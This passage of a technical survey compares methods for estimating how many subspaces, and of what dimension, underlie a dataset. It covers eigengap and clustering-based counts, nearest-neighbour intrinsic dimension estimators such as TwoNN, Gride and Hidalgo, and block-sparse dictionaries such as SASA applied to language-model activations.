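$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\lambda_{n+1} - \lambda_n},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the space spanned by the first $n$ eigenvectors before the change and the same space after it. With $\|E\| = 0.05$, this space can turn by at most 10 degrees in the first list, but by up to 46 degrees in the second. A large gap therefore means that a small change to the graph has little effect on either the count or the grouping.

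That doesn't make the count correct, because the theorem compares one graph with a slightly different graph, and both may link the wrong points. For example, four lines in four dimensions can form two pairs, with 39 degrees between the lines in a pair and 84 degrees between lines from different pairs. If each line has the same number of points, all at distance 1 from the origin, and every edge is weighted by the squared inner product of its endpoints, the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are 0, 0.02, 0.75, 0.75, and 1 for all the rest.

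The largest gap is 0.73, even larger than in the first list, but it gives two subspaces instead of four, one for each pair of lines. Low-rank representation would give exactly four zero eigenvalues for the same points, because the four lines are independent. The estimated number of subspaces can therefore be very stable for each graph and still differ between graphs.

### How the counts compare with known answers

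A common test is Hopkins155, a collection of videos in which two or three objects move independently. The tracked points on each moving object lie near a subspace of at most four dimensions, so the number of subspaces equals the number of motions. Using low-rank representation and the soft threshold, Liu and colleagues estimated this number correctly in 121 of 156 sequences (78 percent), with an average error of 0.25 subspaces.

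The 78 percent is only a little better than always answering "two", which would have been right roughly 70 percent of the time, since the sequences contained 2.3 motions on average. It was also the best result from six cutoffs that the researchers tried on the same sequences. The other five gave between 67 and 75 percent.

Other researchers have tried to avoid a separate counting step. Li, Cheong and Zhou, in *SCAMS*, choose the grouping and the number of groups together. Their method looks for a matrix $G$ whose entry $G_{ij}$ is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The rank of such a matrix is the number of groups. The method maximizes

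$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}G_{ij} - \lambda\,\text{rank}(G) - \gamma\,\|G\|_0,$$

where $\|G\|_0$ is the number of ones. The rank penalty discourages extra groups. The penalty on ones is needed too, because without it the best solution would put all the points in a single group. The researchers kept the weights at $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.005$ throughout their experiments.

They measured success with the Rand index, the fraction of pairs of points on which two groupings agree about whether the two points belong together. On five simulated subspaces with 2 to 10 dimensions each, SCAMS scored above 0.9 at every noise level, while the eigengap rule and the soft threshold deteriorated badly. On Hopkins155, using graphs from low-rank representation, SCAMS and the soft threshold both scored 0.92 and the eigengap rule scored 0.66. SCAMS also stayed above 0.9 on photographs of 5 to 15 people from Extended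 Yale B, which contains 64 images of each person under different lighting.

The Rand index is a weak test of the estimated number of groups, however. With 15 people and 64 photographs of each, putting every photograph in its own group gives 960 groups but still a Rand index of 0.93, because most pairs of photographs show two different people and this grouping correctly separates all of those pairs.

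In *Simultaneous Subspace Clustering and Cluster Number Estimating based on Triplet Relationship*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2019) directly measured the error in the estimated number of subspaces. Their own method uses triplets, which are sets of three points linked in a loop, with each point among the next one's eight strongest neighbours. An accidental link between two subspaces is less likely to be in such a loop. The method starts groups from triplets in dense parts of the graph and stops when the densest remaining triplet mostly overlaps with existing groups. It then merges strongly connected groups and assigns the leftover points.

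The table shows the average error in the estimated number of groups when all three methods used the same kind of graph. COIL-20 contains photographs of 20 objects, each from 72 angles.

| Data | True number | SCAMS | Soft threshold | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Yale B | 8 | 9.26 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Extended Yale B | 15 | 23.60 | 9.06 | 2.08 |
| Extended Yale B | 38 | 81.00 | 28.00 | 4.00 |
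| COIL-20 | 5 | 8.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| COIL-20 | 20 | 37.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| Hopkins155 | 2 or 3 | 3.67 | 1.29 | 0.18 |

With 15 people, SCAMS was off by about 24 on average, while Li and colleagues had reported a Rand index above 0.9 for the same number of people. The two teams used different graphs and image processing, so the results are not directly comparable, but they fit the weakness of the Rand index. The errors of the soft threshold and the triplets generally grow with the true number of groups. Liang and colleagues explain that the largest gap between eigenvalues shrinks as that number increases.

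The choice of graph mattered almost as much as the choice of counting method. The soft threshold's error on Hopkins155 was 1.29 here and 0.25 in the test by Liu and colleagues, who used low-rank representation. When Liang and colleagues switched to another graph for the 38 people, the triplet method's error rose from 4 to 12. They also chose to use eight neighbours by comparing results on Extended Yale B and COIL-20, which probably helped their method somewhat.

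Menon, M and Kalyani (2019), in *Subspace clustering without knowing the number of clusters*, count subspaces by merging small clusters, without using a Laplacian. Their method relies on the same fact as thresholding, that angles vary more within a small subspace than between random subspaces. For 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, both kinds of angle average 90 degrees, but the standard deviation is about 20 degrees within a subspace and about 6 degrees between subspaces. The method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose angles to each other are most similar to the angles within one of them. The estimate is the number of clusters present when even the most similar pair first differs by more than a calculated threshold.

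On 1,000 simulated points from 4, 7 or 10 such subspaces, merging found the right number in every trial. The eigengap rule was right in most trials, with a median error of 0, but its mean error was 13 because it occasionally returned a huge number. On real data, such numbers were common:

| Data | Points | True number | Merging | Eigengap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer gene expression | 801 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
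| Tissue samples | 103 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Indoor wireless signals | 2,000 | 4 | 11 | 1,999 |
| Speech sounds | 4,509 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 39,997 |
| Extended Yale B | 2,432 | 38 | 39 | 2,431 |

Three of the eigengap counts are nearly equal to the number of points because the largest gap was at the far end of the list, among eigenvalues that were not close to zero. Searching only the first hundred gaps would have prevented this, so the table's results partly reflect using the rule without a limit. Setting a limit requires a rough idea of the largest plausible number of subspaces, which may not be available for the features in a language model.

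Merging also had an advantage on the digits and faces, because Menon and colleagues gave it starting clusters that each contained images from only one true group, which is impossible without knowing the groups. Its counts of 10 and 39 show that it merges well from a good start. They had to provide the same kind of starting clusters on Hopkins155, where its average estimate was 2.01 for videos with two motions and 2.2 for videos with three, so it apparently missed the third motion in most of the three-motion videos.

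The results also depended on how the researchers represented the data. For the faces, they used image features designed to be less sensitive to lighting. With raw pixels, the difference between clusters never crossed the threshold, so the method produced no estimate. A user would notice this failure without knowing how many people were in the photographs. With the eigengap rule, the user would have to check the size of the gap to notice such a failure, because every list of eigenvalues has a largest gap, so the rule always returns a number.

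## Measuring dimension from distances between neighbouring points

Neighbour-distance methods estimate the dimension around each point from the distances to its nearest neighbours. They need no model of the whole dataset, so the user doesn't have to decide beforehand how many subspaces there are or which points belong together. Most spectral methods, by contrast, group the points first and estimate each group's dimension afterwards.

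Local methods also allow the dimension to differ from place to place. In the earlier example of a plane and a line in three dimensions, PCA on all the points finds three directions, which matches neither the plane nor the line. Inside a small ball around a point on the plane, the data form a flat disc, and around a point on the line they form a short segment. A local method can therefore return two on the plane and one on the line. It measures intrinsic dimension, so a continuous circle has dimension one.

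### From counting points to measuring distances

Suppose $n$ data points have density $\rho$ near a given point. The number of them within a small distance $r$ of that point is roughly

$$N(r) \approx n\,\rho\,\omega_d\,r^d,$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line, multiplies it by four on a plane and by eight in three dimensions. Comparing two radii removes the unknown density:

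$$d \approx \frac{\log N(r_2) - \log N(r_1)}{\log r_2 - \log r_1}.$$

If 10 points lie within distance 1 of a given point and 40 lie within distance 2, the estimated dimension is $\log 4 / \log 2 = 2$. The density must be nearly uniform out to the larger distance. If the data thin out before that distance, the count grows too slowly and the estimate is too low.

The **Levina–Bickel estimator** uses the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$. If the density is uniform, the $k-1$ nearer neighbours lie at random in the ball of radius $r_k$, and each has probability $u^d$ of being within a fraction $u$ of that radius. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is

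$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the most likely dimension:

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

An estimate from one point is very noisy. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance as $d^2/(k-3)$ when the formula divides by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$. With a true dimension of 10 and 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 2.4, so researchers combine the estimates from many points.

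With $k = 4$, the formula above gives 1.5 times the true dimension on average, and taking the ordinary mean of the estimates over more points does not remove this error. The log ratios have the correct mean, $1/d$, so MacKay and Ghahramani recommended averaging them and then inverting the result, which is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the local estimates. Binnie and colleagues found that this greatly improved the results for small $k$.

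### Two nearest neighbours, or two farther ones

**TwoNN**, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of the distances to the second and first neighbours. For this ratio to exceed some number $t$, the first neighbour must lie in the inner ball of radius $r_2/t$, which has a fraction $t^{-d}$ of the volume. Hence

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}.$$

This is a Pareto distribution, and it implies that $\log\mu$ has mean $1/d$. The estimate from $n$ points is

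$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log\mu_i}.$$

Facco and colleagues instead discard the largest ratios and fit a straight line to the distribution of the rest, but the two versions agree for large samples. The density only has to be uniform as far as the second neighbour, a weaker requirement than for the other two estimators.

The disadvantage is that noise distorts the shortest distances most. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added Gaussian noise to every coordinate. The spiral is one-dimensional, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99 because the noise had scattered the points in all three directions at the scale of nearest-neighbour distances.

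Denti and colleagues proposed **Gride** (the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), which can use neighbours farther away. It takes the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ for any two neighbours with $n_1 < n_2$. Under uniform density, the ratio has the distribution

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1} \quad \text{for } \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalizing constant here. A computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely, because there is no closed formula. Setting $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ recovers TwoNN.

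Researchers usually take the ratio of the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. A larger $k$ makes each ratio more informative. At $k = 1$, the standard deviation of the log ratio is as large as its mean, while at $k = 32$ it is 18 percent of the mean. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates this with curves for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, which overlap less as $k$ grows.

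However, the density must now be uniform out to the $2k$-th neighbour. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between robustness to noise and local uniformity, and lets the size of the neighbourhood vary from point to point. Work on language models tends to use one $k$ per model. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) computes the estimate for a range of $k$ and picks a value by eye where the curve is flat. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses the same criterion. A flat stretch shows that the estimate is insensitive to $k$ there, but the estimate can still be wrong.

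### Principal component analysis on a neighbourhood

Local PCA applies PCA to a point's nearest neighbours and counts the large eigenvalues, which gives the linear dimension of the neighbourhood. On a smooth surface, this count matches the intrinsic dimension if the neighbourhood is small enough to be almost flat. As the neighbourhood grows, curvature adds directions and the count rises.

Points spread evenly along part of a circle show the difference. On an arc of 57 degrees, the second eigenvalue is about 2 percent of the first, and on a half circle it is 19 percent. A common rule counts every eigenvalue above 5 percent of the largest, which gives one dimension for the arc and two for the half circle. TwoNN gives about one for both if the points are dense enough. Two is the right answer when measuring the size of a feature subspace, which favours larger neighbourhoods, but these are also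 more likely to include points from another subspace.

Local PCA's estimates depend heavily on the rule for deciding which eigenvalues count as large. Binnie and colleagues compared eight rules on samples of 5,000 points, using 80 neighbours and the default settings of a standard software package. For a 10-dimensional sphere, the average estimates ranged from 1.0 to 10.5. For a curved 12-dimensional surface in 72 dimensions, they ranged from 11.1 to 23.3. Some rules could be tuned to give the right dimension on a particular dataset, but only within a narrow range of settings that can't be found without already knowing the dimension.

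Local PCA also can't find more than $k$ directions from $k$ neighbours. The distance-based estimators don't have this limit, but they return only the estimated dimension, whereas local PCA also returns the directions.

### Why estimates run low in high dimensions

The mean log ratio in TwoNN is $1/d$, which is 0.33 in three dimensions and 0.01 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 1 percent farther away than the first, so a small error in the distances has a large effect on the estimate. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.005 in the mean log ratio, which corresponds to an error of half a percent in the ratio of the distances.

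| True dimension | Correct mean log ratio | Estimate if the mean is 0.005 too high | Estimate if the mean is 0.005 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 26 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 67 | 200 |

These errors could raise or lower the estimate, but two effects usually lower it. One is a shortage of points. If 5,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, a smaller ball inside it needs a radius of about 0.06 to contain one point on average in three dimensions, and 0.92 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the nearest neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the data extend, so no neighbourhood is local. Reducing the radius to 0.5 would take about $10^{30}$ points.

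The other effect comes from the boundary. In three dimensions, 3 percent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1 percent of its radius, but in a hundred dimensions 63 percent does. Most points in high dimensions are therefore close to the edge, and as the radius around such a point grows, much of the added volume lies outside the data. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the second neighbour is farther away relative to the first than it would be without a boundary, and the estimate comes out low.

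Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured the resulting bias. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. Both underestimated the dimension, and the gap widened sharply as the true dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours for the Levina–Bickel estimator did not remove the bias. The length of the vectors also had little effect, as the estimates hardly changed when the true dimension stayed at 50 and the ball was placed in spaces with more and more dimensions.

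A narrow confidence interval does not rule out this bias, because the interval reflects only random variation, which can be small. With 5,000 independent ratios and a true dimension of 100, the TwoNN estimate would have a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

Treating high-dimensional estimates as lower bounds, as Denti and colleagues recommend, is reasonable for balls and cubes but not in general. Binnie and colleagues tested the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, which is a six-dimensional surface without a boundary. With 2,500 points and larger neighbourhoods, the Levina–Bickel estimate was too high for the rotations but too low for a six-dimensional sphere. A correction worked out on spheres would therefore have made the estimate for the rotations worse. Schulte and Rügamer argue that in neural networks the bias is not consistent from one layer to the next.

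Small feature subspaces, such as the weekday plane, have dimensions in the range where the estimators work best. Estimation becomes difficult again if many features are active together, because their dimensions add up. Twenty independent planes, all active and filled with points, give a local dimension of 40.

### From local dimensions to a number of subspaces

If different parts of the data have different dimensions, those differences can help to separate subspaces. *Less is More* (2025) reports that local dimensions in language models vary widely. It sampled 60,000 token activations, removed duplicates, and applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token. Some of the variation must be sampling error, because an estimate from 128 ratios has a standard deviation of about 9 percent even if all of TwoNN's assumptions hold. The spread of estimates also doesn't show how many distinct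 regions produced it.

Allegra, Facco and colleagues (2019), in *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension*, developed a method for finding such regions, called **Hidalgo** (the heterogeneous intrinsic dimension algorithm). It assumes that the data come from $K$ regions, where region $j$ has dimension $d_j$ and contains a share $p_j$ of the points. The TwoNN ratios then follow a mixture of Pareto distributions:

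$$P(\mu) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,d_j\,\mu^{-(d_j+1)}.$$

The ratios alone are not enough to sort the points, because their distributions overlap too much. If half the points come from a region of dimension 4 and half from a region of dimension 9, the best possible rule assigns a point to dimension 9 when its ratio is below 1.18. Even when the dimensions are known, this rule is right only 65 percent of the time. Allegra and colleagues tested the ratios alone on overlapping Gaussian clouds of these dimensions, with 1,000 points each. The resulting grouping had a normalized mutual information below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means unrelated to the truth and 1 means perfect.

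Hidalgo therefore also assumes that neighbouring points usually belong to the same region. For each of a point's three nearest neighbours, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 that the neighbour comes from the same region. The algorithm starts from random assignments and repeatedly redraws each point's region, the dimensions and the shares, each conditional on the rest. With this assumption, the score for dimensions 4 and 9 rose above 0.9, and the estimated dimensions were 4.1 and 9.0.

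To find the number of regions, $K$, the researchers ran the algorithm with increasing values of $K$ and stopped when the average log-posterior (the log of the model's probability given the data, up to a constant) no longer improved. They tested this on five partly intersecting Gaussian clouds with dimensions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. The log-posterior peaked at the correct value, $K = 5$, with estimated dimensions of 0.9, 1.9, 4.2, 4.6 and 8.9 and a score of 0.89. It also peaked at $K = 5$ when they bent the clouds onto a circle, a torus and other curved surfaces, although the method then assigned some points to the wrong regions.

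These are good results, but the researchers chose the three neighbours and the 0.8 using the same kinds of artificial data. The scores were poor throughout with two neighbours, and poor with ten whenever there were five regions. Hidalgo is also slow on large samples. It took about half an hour for 30,000 points on one processor core, and the time grows roughly with the square of the number of points, so a million activations would take about three weeks.

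Equal dimensions are a more basic problem. If two subspaces both have dimension $d$, the mixture becomes

$$p_1\,d\,\mu^{-(d+1)} + p_2\,d\,\mu^{-(d+1)} = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)},$$

because the shares add up to one. This is exactly the distribution for a single subspace of dimension $d$. A hundred planes would also produce it, so no amount of data can reveal their number from the ratios. The same holds for any other method that uses only local dimensions, since every point has dimension two whichever plane it is on. If each activation lies in one subspace, the number of distinct dimensions is at best a lower limit on the number of subspaces.

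Hidalgo can still separate regions of equal dimension if they are far apart, but only through its assumption about neighbours. In a simulation of a folding protein, it found four regions, with dimensions 11.8, 12.9, 13.2 and 22.7. The dimensions 12.9 and 13.2 are almost equal, but Allegra and colleagues explain that the method treats spatially separated regions as distinct. Most of the folded shapes were in the region of dimension 22.7 and most of the unfolded ones were in the other three, so Hidalgo found more regions than the two states the researchers were comparing. Feature subspaces are harder to separate by location because they all pass through the origin.

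Studies of language models often don't attempt this separation. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN and Gride to 28 models, but they assumed that the activations lie on a single surface and left Hidalgo for future work.

If several features are active at once, even correct local dimensions may not reveal the individual features. In the earlier example of 100 feature planes with two active at a time, the local dimension is four almost everywhere if the points fill the planes. Local PCA could at least distinguish many of the pairs, because their neighbourhoods span different directions, but recovering the 100 planes would still require finding the directions that different pairs share.

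## Learning the subspaces and their sizes together

Researchers use a **block-sparse dictionary** to look for these shared directions from the start. The dictionary is a learned collection of small groups of directions, each spanning a subspace. It rebuilds every activation by adding points from a few of these subspaces. For the 100 feature planes, it needs only 100 two-dimensional groups, not an entry for each pair.

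Researchers who train these dictionaries argue that activations are sums of a few low-dimensional parts, and that the dictionaries match this structure while ordinary SAEs break such parts into fragments. Training could also show how many dimensions each feature has, because a group can leave spare directions unused. But the researcher still has to choose the number of groups and, usually, their maximum size.

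Some learned models are closer to a union of subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and a low-dimensional subspace around it, so a region may correspond to a combination of features rather than a single feature.

### Why single directions multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi give one purely geometric reason why an SAE might use more than two directions to represent a plane. Suppose an SAE can use only one direction at a time for the points on a circle of radius $t$. With $N$ evenly spaced lines through the centre, the worst-placed point is $90/N$ degrees from the nearest line, which leaves an error of $t\sin(90°/N)$. Keeping the error below 10 percent of the radius takes 16 lines, and keeping it below 1 percent takes 158. If the SAE can use two directions together, two are enough to represent every point exactly.

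For a $d$-dimensional feature and at most $k$ directions at once, with $k < d$, they prove that an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If an SAE uses one direction at a time for an eight-dimensional feature, the exponent is 7, so making the error ten times smaller raises the bound by a factor of ten million. With four directions at a time the exponent is only 1, and with eight at a time, eight directions are enough.

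They found a similar jump in a synthetic test, where each activation was a sum of four features drawn from 256, with known dimensions from 1 to 16. When the SAE could use 64 directions per activation, about 32 directions carried most of a typical 16-dimensional feature. When it could use only 32 per activation, the number of directions carrying the feature rose to 647, and the SAE captured less than half of the feature's variance. Four-dimensional features took about eight directions in both cases.

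The geometric bound does not explain well why 77 directions respond to month names in Mistral 7B. A ring of months needs only two directions at once, and that SAE uses an average of 285 per activation. Dalili and Mahdavi's other explanation, the training penalty, fits better. Many SAEs, including this one, train with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the coefficients. A point at distance 1, halfway between two perpendicular directions, has coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41. An extra direction pointing straight at it needs a single coefficient of 1, so adding that direction lowers the penalty even though the first two already span the plane.

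Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the points are spread evenly and the penalty is not too strong, adding any new direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the average loss. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of directions instead of using a penalty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested SAEs of that kind on sums of synthetic circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. The SAEs captured whole subspaces only near a particular level of sparsity, although the shapes could be recovered afterwards at other levels too.

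### Groups that can shrink

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), has $K$ groups of $r$ directions each. For an activation $h$, an encoder matrix $E_k$ computes $r$ coordinates for group $k$. SASA keeps the $s$ groups whose coordinate lists have the greatest length and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat h = \sum_{k \in T(h)} U_k E_k h.$$

Here $T(h)$ is the set of groups it keeps, and the columns of $U_k$ are the directions of group $k$. Using several coordinates within a group adds no penalty, so the $\ell_1$ incentive to add directions disappears.

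To let the groups differ in size, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

$$\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|U_k E_k\|_*.$$

The **nuclear norm** $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A simple case shows how it can remove directions. Suppose a group contributes variance $v$ along one direction and reproduces it at strength $w$, where 1 means full strength. The cost of that direction is $v(1-w)^2 + \lambda w$, which is smallest at

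$$w = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v},$$

or at zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 90 percent of its strength, while one with variance 0.05 disappears. The variance is an average over all activations, including those where the group is inactive, so a rare feature loses directions more easily than a common one of the same shape.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective can recover a feature exactly in one idealized setting. The points of a single feature are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, one group is active at a time, $r$ is at least $d$, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and $t^2/d$. Every optimal solution then assigns almost all the points to one group, which spans exactly the right subspace. Dividing the sphere between two groups doesn't help because each part still varies in all $d$ directions, so the objective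 penalizes all of them in both groups.

The theorem concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. It doesn't extend to several features at once, where the encoder also has to pick the right groups, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave this case open. Weekdays don't meet the theorem's assumptions if they are seven separate states, because they don't fill a circle evenly.

A test with known subspaces gives a better idea of how accurate the sizes are. Dalili and Mahdavi summed eight features at a time out of 128, with dimensions from 1 to 8, and trained 128 groups of width 10. They measured a group's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90 percent of the sum of their squares:

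| | One-dimensional features | Eight-dimensional features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, the rank hardly depended on the feature's size. The penalty separated small features from large ones, but one-dimensional features were still estimated to have four dimensions on average. This was also an easy case for estimating sizes, since the number of groups matched the true number of features.

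Training doesn't choose the number of groups $K$, and an auxiliary loss makes it harder to tell whether $K$ was too large. If a coordinate stays inactive for a set number of training steps, this loss trains it on the remaining error. Empty groups would be a useful sign that $K$ was too large, but the loss makes spare groups less likely to stay empty. The group width $r$ also affects how many groups are used. When Dalili and Mahdavi used groups of width 8 for 12-dimensional features, each feature took two groups.

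### What the groups captured in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary of 4,096 groups of width 6, with 20 groups active per token. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions, training tokens and active coordinates. Among other measures, they compared absorption, which occurs when the units that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive and other units represent it instead. They tested for it using words' first letters and ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

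| GPT-2 measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting a unit's activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA's groups kept related values together much better than SAE directions did. For example, a single group selected to detect weekdays could usually also be used to identify which weekday the text mentioned, while up to six SAE directions were less reliable for this. But SASA's reconstruction was less accurate, losing 1.3 percent of the prediction quality, about four times as much as the best SAE. Its groups were also harder to describe in words, perhaps because each one covers several related values.

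On Mistral 7B, mean first-letter absorption was 26 percent with SASA and 66 percent with a published SAE. The two dictionaries also differed in size, training data and number of active coordinates, so grouping may not account for the whole improvement.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral uses these subspaces. They gave it prompts that repeated a sentence up to the name of a month, so that the month was the natural next word. Removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 percent. Doing the same with the next-best month group lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the month group raised the probability from 6 to 79 percent, while control vectors never raised it above 8.3 percent. This is good evidence that one group carries much of the month information,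 but the 41 percent probability left after the removal suggests some of it is elsewhere.

A group can also combine features that a researcher might want to count separately. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues define parts that are never active together as separate features, so by their definition this group may contain four.

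The best width depends on the concept too. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active coordinates, reducing the width from 6 to 2 lowered first-letter absorption from 14.9 to 7.7 percent but raised family absorption from 7.9 to 19.3 percent. Tuning the width on first letters would therefore lead to smaller subspaces than tuning it on weekdays and countries.

### Groups of fixed size

Fel and colleagues developed three block-sparse featurizers for vision models. Each has $G$ groups of $b$ directions and rebuilds an activation by adding the active groups' contributions. They differ in how they compute a group's coordinates and decide which groups are active:

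| Design | Coordinates | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | From a separately learned encoder | The $k$ with the longest coordinate lists |
| Grassmannian | From projection onto the group's own perpendicular directions, times a learned scale | The $k$ with the longest coordinate lists |
| Group Lasso | From a separately learned encoder | Those longer than a threshold |

The Group Lasso version also shrinks the groups it keeps. With a threshold $\theta$, it multiplies the coordinates $z_g$ of group $g$ by

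$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\, 0\right).$$

If $\theta = 1$, a list of length 4 shrinks to length 3, and a list of length 0.8 becomes zero. The number of active groups can therefore vary between activations, whereas the other two designs always use $k$. In all three, only the length of the list matters, so the unit is the subspace, and rotating the directions within a group changes nothing.

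None of the designs has a penalty like SASA's that lowers a group's rank, so the researcher chooses both the maximum group size $b$ and the number of groups $G$. Reconstruction alone can't determine either choice, so Fel and colleagues also used description length, which favoured groups of two to four dimensions, and the stable rank, which averaged about three.

These designs can represent a curved feature with a single group. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, which has intrinsic dimension one and linear dimension three. One three-dimensional group reconstructed the whole helix, while an SAE split it into short arcs.

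### One feature, several groups

A feature won't necessarily end up in a group that is large enough to hold it. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian design on 128 synthetic features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Each activation was a sum of four features. The dictionary had 256 three-dimensional groups with four active at a time, a setup that should have been close to ideal.

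They trained it ten times from different random starting points and counted how many groups were needed to explain 80 percent of each feature's variance. A feature needed one, two, or more than eight groups, and the number often changed between runs. Every feature fitted into one group in at least one run, so none was inherently too complex for one group. Reducing the number of groups to 128, one for each feature, didn't stop features from splitting across groups. Allowing eight active groups instead of four made the splitting worse, and every feature then split.

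This splitting is called over-segmentation because the dictionary represents one true subspace as several. The two groups that share a feature are usually almost perpendicular and capture complementary parts of it, so a search for near-duplicate groups would miss them. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two groups in a pair began to specialize in the same feature at about the same time, became somewhat more alike, and then moved apart. The researchers guess that each group learns mainly from the activations on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between the two, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

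A rule called **Tournament Top-K** reduced the problem. It goes through the groups in order of strength and skips any group that overlaps too much with one already accepted. If two groups come to overlap strongly, the one that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. In a test where some features tended to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 percent.

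The opposite error also occurs: a three-dimensional group sometimes absorbed as many as three separate one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent this by mixing groups of one, two and three dimensions, but all four of their selection rules failed. The simplest rule favoured the large groups, because their coordinate vectors tend to be longer, and correcting for size made it favour the small ones. They calculated that the right assignment of features to groups would have reconstructed the data better than equal groups did. Training couldn't reach that assignment because moving a feature to another group temporarily makes the reconstruction worse, which is a serious problem for the idea that training will find the sizes by itself.

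In real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few groups at once to see the effect of most features. A trained dictionary may therefore have many more active groups than features, or fewer where groups have merged.

Labels can help keep a concept in one group. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used outlines of objects in photographs to initialize the groups and to reward each group for responding to its object. For categories left out of the guidance, one group per category detected the object 66 percent of the time, with false alarms on about 5 percent of the other images. By the same measure, a dictionary that had the same labels but lacked their initialization and adaptive weighting reached 59 percent. They used 75 groups because there were 75 categories, so the method doesn't help estimate an unknown number of groups.

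### Dividing the whole space

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) let the number of subspaces change during training. They assume that features come in sets, such as all possible values of the previous token. They also assume that only one feature in a set can be active at a time and that different sets vary independently. Their method, **neighbor distance minimization** (NDM), divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces, with the aim of giving each set its own.

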